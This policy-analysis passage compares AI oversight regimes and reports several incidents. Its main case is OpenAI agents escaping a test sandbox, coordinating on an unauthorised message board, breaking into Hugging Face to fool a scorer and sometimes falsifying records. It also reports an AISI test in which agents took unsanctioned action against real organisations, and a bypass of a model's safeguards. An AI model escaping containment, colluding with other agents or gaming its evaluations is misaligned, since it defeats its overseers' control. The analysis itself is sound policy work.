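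The Act gives neither group any special protection. It requires the lead auditor to sign the report, which encourages care but also identifies someone to sue. It creates no right for members of the public to sue over violations and no body that can disqualify a bad auditor. The Act may therefore leave careful auditors too exposed to lawsuits from the developer while giving others too few ways to hold careless auditors accountable.

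Brundage and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour for auditors and researchers who act in good faith, follow good practice and disclose problems responsibly. They warn against complete immunity, which could leave nobody liable when a model that passed an audit causes harm. They also want an oversight body to inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from those who fall short, as a public board does for the auditors of American listed companies. Illinois could adopt the safe harbour on its own, but an oversight body would make more sense at the national level, since the same few auditors will probably examine the same few companies wherever the law requires audits.

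## Voluntary government testing in the United States and Britain

Government testers in the United States and Britain run the models themselves, sometimes before release, whereas Illinois's auditors will mostly read a developer's records. This testing depends on developers' agreement, and neither country has a law requiring them to submit a model for it or to act on a bad result.

### The testers and their terms

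The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to MeriTalk, it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

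The agreements allow testing before and after release. Developers can also supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers need these versions because a model's refusal shows little about what it could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that developers never released, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. However, CAISI can test only the models that developers choose to share.

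Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret environment, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The agency and Anthropic also built filters for dangerous nuclear questions, and they are sharing the method with other developers. A private auditor could hardly do this testing, because judging the models' answers requires classified knowledge.

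Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, studied more than 30 advanced systems in roughly its first two years. It works with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and has tested some models jointly with the United States.

| | CAISI agreements | June 2026 executive order | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Those the developer provides, sometimes without safeguards | Those above a secret threshold for hacking ability | Those the developer provides, and open-weight models |
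| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Before and after release |
| Publication | Some reports, with a reported pause from June 2026 | Assessments shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Many results, tools and methods |
| What the developer must do with the result | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The table shows a pause because administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they put the executive order into effect. Some findings still came out in July, when the AI Security Institute published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. Testers can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but only once everyone else can download it too.

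Testing can itself be dangerous. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents at AISI took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". To its credit, the institute published an incident report. It also changed its security and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through the software supply chain. A government that asks for models without safeguards therefore has to contain them at least as well as the developer would.

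### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. The company kept it from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first.

A British test supported Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. The AI Security Institute had built a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

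No authority could have required Anthropic to hold the model back, and the White House briefly considered changing that. According to CSIS, this was the first time the Trump administration had looked at government review of models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which models with major security implications would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe".

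That would have amounted to a licensing system, and it was dropped. By late May the White House had a voluntary order ready to sign and had invited leading AI executives (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). President Trump postponed it over concerns about regulation (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026), then signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

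The Mythos case is good evidence that a developer can show restraint without a law, but only weak evidence that others would, because Anthropic's models were ahead of its rivals' in hacking ability and it had less to lose by waiting. Anthropic also decided itself when to end the wait. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave trusted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5.

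### The June 2026 executive order

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The definition does not depend on training compute.

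A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can find and repair weaknesses early. The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools.

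Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. They may not use the order's testing section to require a licence or any other approval before a model is released.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The EU's Code suggests at least 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) for most evaluations. The American maximum is therefore close to the EU's suggested minimum, although an agency with its tests ready can do a lot in a month.

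The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but points to the lasting institutions it creates, such as the classified tests. A later government could make the scheme compulsory fairly easily if Congress gave it the power. But the scheme tests only for hacking ability, so it wouldn't cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens.

### The export directive

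On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory approval, his administration applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that much weaker models, including some already on sale, could do the same. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but makes the model refuse harmless programming requests more often. It also says that CAISI tested the old and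 new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the problem as minor, and the public has only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's own list includes:

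- earlier government access to its most capable models and their safeguards;
- prompt warnings about serious ways around those safeguards;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work on a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

The episode suggests that Washington has some power over a release. Export law let officials restrict a model within days, faster than any of the procedures in the EU or the states. But a rule about nationality was a poor fit for the problem, because anyone can exploit a weak safeguard, including an American citizen. The rule addressed the danger only because Anthropic couldn't block foreign nationals alone. A company with reliable identity checks could have kept serving Americans without fixing the safeguard.

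Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the result as an ad hoc regulatory environment. A developer could reasonably conclude that it should cooperate with testers, but it couldn't tell from any published rule which finding would lead to another ban. Anthropic asked for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

### The hardest British test

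The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help.

The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had left a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but it left none in this one, so a model had to discover its own way in.

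| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its simulated networks before.

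Twelve runs are a small sample, but the result is hard to explain by luck. If p is the model's true success rate, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p¹². Setting this to 5% gives:

p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

The true success rate on this network is therefore at least about 78%, with 95% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less conclusive, because AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

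How far the result applies to real companies is much less certain. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the limits that AISI acknowledged:

- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so members of the public would not get the same help.
- The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching or responding.
- It was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users.
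- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords or other login details.

The setup mistake matters most for interpreting the result because the models began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The test is therefore better evidence of what they can do inside a network than of whether they can get into one. AISI plans to test these abilities separately in the next version. The missing security team also matters, since a defender who noticed the attack might have stopped it within 15 hours.

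In other ways, the tests may understate what the models can do. The models had no internet access, and AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI can also no longer use Zero Energy to tell which of two very strong models is more dangerous, except by comparing how quickly and cheaply each one succeeds. It had expected the network to stay difficult for much longer. Any testing system, voluntary or compulsory, will have this problem if models improve faster than officials can build tests.

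### What followed from the finding

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs at the median time would take about 185 hours one after another, nearly twice the hours in those four days, so the testers must have run several at once. OpenAI launched the model and published its safety documentation on 17 November. AISI published its findings on 1 December, so for two weeks customers could use the model without knowing how it had performed in AISI's tests.

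OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI defines this level partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. AISI's result changed no legal duty, but it supports the rating. Without it, outsiders would have had only OpenAI's word that the model was this capable.

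OpenAI said that it launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who want fuller help with security work. It isn't clear how much AISI's test influenced these measures. Astra had already performed well enough in OpenAI's own early tests that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level, so it may well have planned the restrictions anyway.

The clearest response came from network defenders. On the day AISI published, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the risk had changed for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised organisations to reassess their risks, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. A hospital could follow this advice whether or not it used OpenAI's products. But the advice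 also moves much of the work from one developer to thousands of organisations, many of which struggle to update their systems even within weeks.

No authority is known to have ordered OpenAI to change or delay the model because of the test. Britain's government, unlike the European Commission, has no power to do so.

### Whether voluntary testing is enough

Supporters can argue first that voluntary testing moves quickly. CAISI signed up five leading American developers without waiting for Congress, and AISI can design a new test as soon as the old one becomes too easy. If lawmakers had written a hacking test into a statute in April 2026, the best models could probably have passed it by November.

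Trust also helps testers get better evidence. A developer that expects a fine for every bad result has reason to give officials only the minimum and to dispute each finding. Under the voluntary agreements, companies hand over unreleased models with the safeguards off, and Anthropic has promised engineers to work with the testers. Governments can also contribute secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that developers don't have.

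A developer with something to hide can decline to be tested. It can also withdraw after a bad result, offer only a weaker model, or release the model while the testers are still working. Companies that want government contracts or fear another export ban may feel they have little choice but to take part, but that pressure works best on large, well-known companies with a lot to lose.

Responsibility in Washington is also badly divided. CAISI knows the most about testing models but can only make recommendations. The NSA decides which models the executive order covers, the Treasury organises the sharing of software vulnerabilities, and the Energy Department handles nuclear risks. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap", because the officials who understand the models best can't control a release, while those with more power often lack specialised knowledge. The export officials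 who restricted Fable 5 work in the Commerce Department, which also contains CAISI, yet the restriction still looked improvised.

CAISI's independence is also fragile. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had been a researcher at Anthropic. A director who can lose the job that quickly, and whose reports officials can withhold, is poorly placed to publish results that embarrass the government or a company it favours.

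Voluntary testing has produced better evidence about dangerous abilities than any of the disclosure laws, so governments should keep it. Its weakness is that it places no obligations on developers once the tests are done. A law could require developers to take part, wait for the result and explain in writing why they consider a release safe, while leaving the tests to specialists. That would preserve most of the speed and expertise, though it would probably reduce trust somewhat.

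### Federal pre-emption of state laws

Voluntary testing would matter even more if the state laws no longer applied. The Trump administration wants Congress to pass a light national law that would override, or pre-empt, state rules on AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it.

That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on how courts rule and how much money states could lose. The Justice Department joined xAI in challenging a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, but the department isn't known to have sued over any of the state safety laws.

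In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a short legislative framework of seven non-binding recommendations, including one on pre-emption of state laws. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from early June, is more detailed. It would create a federal system for governing AI and temporarily displace certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The displacement would reportedly last three years. As of early December 2026, Congress isn't known to have passed the draft or any other law overriding the state safety laws.

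A single national law has advantages. Developers now face different reporting deadlines in different states, and a federal agency could hire specialists that most states can't afford. CSIS suggests that Congress treat the state laws as experiments and build on the lessons from them.

The timing of a temporary ban could undermine this. If a three-year ban began in early 2027 and covered Illinois, it would last until 2030, and the compulsory audits due from 2028 would start two years late, if at all. Congress would have to decide on a permanent system without any evidence from the only state that had required audits. Unless the federal law imposed duties of its own, a developer could also stop publishing its safety framework and turn away the government's testers.

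## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and California's lawsuit

By July 2026, OpenAI had published a safety framework, was legally required in California to follow it, and had agreed to let American and British officials test its models. That month, AI agents in one of the company's internal tests escaped and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack.

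### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. To see their full ability, it had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. It ran the models as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the open internet, but they escaped. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that the public downloads.

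Two OpenAI models took part in the break-in. An internal research model did most of the hacking. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and never planned to release it. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

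Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal the answers. Many already had a correct answer, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject it because they hadn't obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack didn't help them.

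OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI also found that similar cheating had become more common during the research model's training. Measuring only the model's hacking ability would have missed both problems.

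METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, or roughly 72 per person per day. To read them, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI decided which dates and questions they could investigate and could remove unpublished information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

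METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about editing and redactions. Its findings about the agents are still fairly solid, because they rest on the agents' own messages and transcripts. But its remit didn't include how OpenAI's staff had investigated the incident.

### Who noticed, and who told whom

OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

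| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, which they allow to continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | Another alert reveals that agents have taken over an internal service; OpenAI takes it offline and resumes testing on 7 July | OpenAI's incident responders |
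| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is safe | OpenAI says it didn't yet suspect its own agents |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security team |
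| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

The company therefore had its first warning about eight weeks before it understood what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the same report that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June, staff knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board and a way through the network, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. The leaders who handled the 5 July alert didn't know how important the message board was, although another team had seen agents using it in May. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

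The 19 July alert was about OpenAI's own research systems, not Hugging Face. Agents had turned to those systems and gained administrator control of part of them. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role, though Hugging Face's investigators had already found traces of an OpenAI system.

Accounts conflict over how OpenAI discovered its agent's role. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which retells a Reuters investigation, reports that the companies first communicated on 20 July. Sources told Reuters that Hugging Face's announcement led OpenAI to realise its agent was responsible, while OpenAI credits its own alert. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained inaccuracies but didn't specify them. The difference could matter in court because it affects whether OpenAI can claim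 that its monitoring eventually worked.

Authorities learned of the attack in several ways:

- Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement by 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified the attacker. Fox Business names the FBI.
- OpenAI said that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It isn't clear when it first did so.
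- The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*.
- A European Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about incidents before they became public, as *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports.
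- California's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to Mission Local.

Ogles and Ramirez (2026), who lead the cybersecurity subcommittee of the House of Representatives, wrote to OpenAI on 31 July about the security of testing environments. By then, the company had published the basic facts.

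During Hugging Face's investigation, commercial AI models refused to analyse records of the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from a hacker. The company's staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines. Safeguards that help protect the public can therefore also slow down the people responding to an attack.

### What California alleges

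California's lawsuit appears to be the first of its kind by an American state, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The state's Attorney General filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco on 16 November. It makes four main allegations, which no court has tested.

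| Allegation | Public support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests | OpenAI's own timeline shows weeks of escapes before the attack | Which promises were misleading when OpenAI made them |
| OpenAI broke its own internal policies | Little so far | Which policies, and who broke them |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | California says that OpenAI admitted this to Bonta's office | What counted as a loss of control, and how serious each case was |
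| OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages | California's description | Whether OpenAI had a legal right to withhold more |

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because it could include both an agent that opened a forbidden web page and the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. It is small compared with the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in the July test alone, but that is not very reassuring, since a single incident can involve 700 agents.

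California also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's records are stronger evidence that an escape was foreseeable than that an attack on another company was. Agents had used exposed Hugging Face accounts in May, but it isn't clear whether anyone at OpenAI knew this before July.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions, and said OpenAI would keep cooperating with Bonta's office.

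OpenAI is right that its competitors have similar problems. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). But competitors' problems don't rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. The improvements OpenAI made after July don't show whether its earlier promises were true, though they may persuade a judge that a broad court order is unnecessary.

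### The legal route

*People v. OpenAI* relies on two older laws that weren't written for AI. One of them, California's unfair competition law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state can use it against statements likely to deceive the public. Section 17206 of the Business and Professions Code sets a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If each misleading statement were one violation, the maximum penalty for ten statements would be $25,000. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

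A public nuisance is something that unreasonably endangers or interferes with a whole community, such as a polluted river. California courts have also applied the idea to companies' products. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a ruling that three companies had to pay to deal with lead paint in older homes. Bonta argues that OpenAI's unsafe tests put infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. OpenAI could reply that the attack mainly harmed one company and that it has since shut down the model responsible.

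Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The changes to its practices could matter more than the money. The court could, for example, require OpenAI to stop a test whenever agents reach the internet without permission, and could punish the company for disobeying.

SB 53 is not one of the two legal grounds in the complaint's title, but California could still use it indirectly, because the state's unfair competition law treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. Bonta's allegations closely resemble breaches of SB 53's rules on following safety frameworks and on false statements. It is unclear whether the state will rely on this argument.

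As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on the case. Bot Mutiny's October article mentions an earlier lawsuit over Hugging Face, but little is known about it or about any other private claim. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and his company has worked closely with OpenAI since. A victim that depends on good relations with leading developers may prefer not to sue, which is one reason to let public officials bring these cases.

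Criminal law is also a poor fit, because no person is known to have intended the break-in. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that deliberately did the same thing would probably have violated the federal computer crime law. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its report to law enforcement.

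### Whether the existing rules applied

Most rules for large AI models take effect when a company releases one, but OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking. The public record mostly establishes which rules applied to that model in July 2026, but any claim about whether those rules, or stricter ones, would have prevented or revealed the attack is an inference.

**Published safety framework.** SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework extends to extensive internal use, so in principle it covered this kind of model, but it didn't prevent the attack. OpenAI (2026) said in its July announcement that its safety committees would review the incident under the framework once the investigation was complete. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

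A more specific framework might have helped. If OpenAI had publicly promised to halt any test in which agents got around network controls, the staff on call on 27 June would have had a clear reason to stop the test. If they had ignored the promise, the attorney general would have had a much simpler case.

The research model's training runs began in May or June, so California might not have received the quarterly summary of risks from internal use until after the attack. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the underlying assessments public, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Under that version, outsiders would still have learned only about risks OpenAI had already recognised.

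**Incident report.** In the state's view, SB 53 didn't require an incident report because nobody died or was injured and the damage was not catastrophic. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it exempts tests "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the exemption as covering OpenAI's test. That is open to question, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking and nobody had asked the agents to falsify records of their own actions. METR found some falsification, all of it small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. But the agents were mainly trying to fool the scorer, so it would be hard to prove that they meant to deceive OpenAI.

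A compulsory report on the attack would have added little, because OpenAI announced its role the day after discovering it, two weeks before the 4 August deadline that SB 53 would have set. Reports on the earlier escapes could have been far more useful. If OpenAI had had to report the takeover of its internal service on 5 July, officials might have asked why testing was about to resume. But they would have had less than a week to act before the attack, and California's emergency office has no power to stop a test.

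Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the EU's AI Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI later filed a formal report on a separate incident, in which its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the European Commission would not say when the report arrived. If OpenAI had discovered and reported the takeover promptly, regulators could have learned, well before the attack on Hugging Face, that its agents were escaping.

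The EU's threshold is also unclear. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* says that OpenAI did not formally report another incident, known as "RubyGems", although officials knew about it.

After its own cybersecurity incidents, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls for the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents (Ziosi, 2026). A duty to report near misses would be a practical first step.

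No law required **third-party audits** in July 2026, and Illinois's requirement starts in 2028. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly audits. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believed it would have covered this incident.

Timing would have limited what a yearly audit could catch. The first message between agents dates from 12 May and the attack began on 11 July, 60 days later. If an audit lasted 90 days and could begin at any point in the year, the chance that it would overlap with those 60 days is:

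(60 + 90) / 365 ≈ 0.41

Even an auditor who was present would have had to examine the research systems as well as the safety paperwork. Interviewing the team that noticed the messages in May or reviewing the 27 June decision could have revealed the problem. An audit with that access would have had a reasonable chance of helping, but one that only compared documents with promises probably wouldn't have helped.

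Audits after an incident may be easier to justify. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months and would need deep access. No law gave METR such access in July, so it had to accept OpenAI's terms.

**Government testing.** Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither Britain nor the United States required OpenAI to submit its internal research model. In August, Fortune (2026) described an unpublished American framework under which companies would submit models for review 30 days before release. A model with no planned release would not trigger that review.

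A government test would probably have confirmed that the model was good at hacking, which OpenAI was already trying to measure. OpenAI's failure was in how it contained and monitored the model, and testing the model alone reveals little about that. Officials would have needed to inspect the sandbox, the alerts and the staff's authority to stop a run. Having a government run the tests wouldn't remove the danger either, as the incident during the British institute's own hacking test showed.

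**Ethics review.** No known ethics committee rule applied to OpenAI's test, and China's Measures apply only in mainland China. A committee would very likely have approved a test meant to find dangerous abilities before release, but it could have asked for an emergency plan and named someone outside the project who had to be told of any escape. If changes in risk had to be reported to the committee, as in China, the June decision might not have been left to the on-call staff, provided that someone recognised the escape as a change in risk.

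OpenAI's technical report says that monitoring the company already uses for public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI needed to let the models attempt attacks to measure their ability, but it could have kept monitoring them. The company has since promised closer monitoring of agents' reasoning, more isolated sandboxes and less internet access. Regulators could require these precautions during internal tests without slowing the release of ordinary products.

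### Liability after the event

California's lawsuit covers the model that most AI rules missed. It relies on general laws on deception and nuisance, which don't depend on a release date or a compute threshold. A court can also order a company to produce records. The figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI's dealings with the attorney general, and METR had no authority to demand comparable information.

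The complaint also makes a good argument from fairness, that governments and businesses should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace passwords and hire outside specialists because of a test it had no part in. If developers expect to pay for such damage, they have more reason to spend money on containment beforehand.

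But a lawsuit begins only after something has gone wrong, and damages can't undo a catastrophe. The case may also take years, while OpenAI replaces its models every few months. By the time a judge ordered the company to fix the July sandbox, that system might no longer exist. A broader order to use "adequate safeguards" would stay relevant longer, but it would be as hard to enforce as a vague safety framework.

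Lawsuits can also discourage companies from disclosing failures. When KQED reported on the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. A competitor could conclude from *People v. OpenAI* that publishing a detailed report would give prosecutors evidence against it. This concern is weaker for the Hugging Face attack, which the victim had already reported, than for escapes that nobody outside the company noticed. For those escapes, lawmakers could require confidential reports, reduce penalties for prompt reporting, and punish concealment more heavily than the escape itself.

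## Where the frameworks agree, differ and leave gaps

California sued OpenAI under general laws, partly because few AI rules clearly covered the model that attacked Hugging Face. Comparing the regimes shows other cases where most of the rules might not cover a model or a harm.

| Regime | What triggers coverage | When control applies | Who checks | Evidence required | What the public sees | Deadline for reporting incidents | What an authority can do |
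|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: ethics review | Research in mainland China that may pose ethical risks | Before the project, then every 6 or 12 months | Company committee or service centre; expert panel for listed projects | Project plan and risk assessment | Nothing | Changes in risk go to the committee | Penalise under other laws |
| China: registration | Public services that can shape opinion | Before launch | The company, then CAC | Sampled tests with pass marks | Service name and registration number | No fixed deadline | Suspend the service |
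| EU: systemic-risk models | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or chosen by the Commission | Development onwards (Code); mainly from market entry (Act) | The company, outside evaluators with exceptions, the AI Office | Model evaluations and a risk report | Summary of training content; some safety summaries | 2 to 15 days (Code) | Test, restrict or recall the model; fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| South Korea: largest models | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, plus two other criteria | Throughout the model's life | The company | Results of its risk assessment | Nothing | No fixed deadline | Inspect, order a correction, fine up to 30 million won |
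| Japan | Any business that develops or uses AI | No set stage | Nobody routinely | Cooperation with the government | What officials choose to publish | None | Advise and publicise |
| California | Above 10²⁶ FLOP; main duties above $500 million revenue | Internal use and release | The company | Safety framework and risk summaries | Framework and model reports | 15 days | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
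| New York, from 2027 | As in California | Internal use and release | The company | As in California | As in California, plus a list of developers | 72 hours | Write further rules; sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, from 2027 | As in California | Internal use and release | An outside auditor, from 2028 | As in California, plus an audit | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | 72 hours | Sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
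| American and British testing | The developer's agreement | Before or after release | Government testers | Access to the model | Some results | None | Recommend changes |

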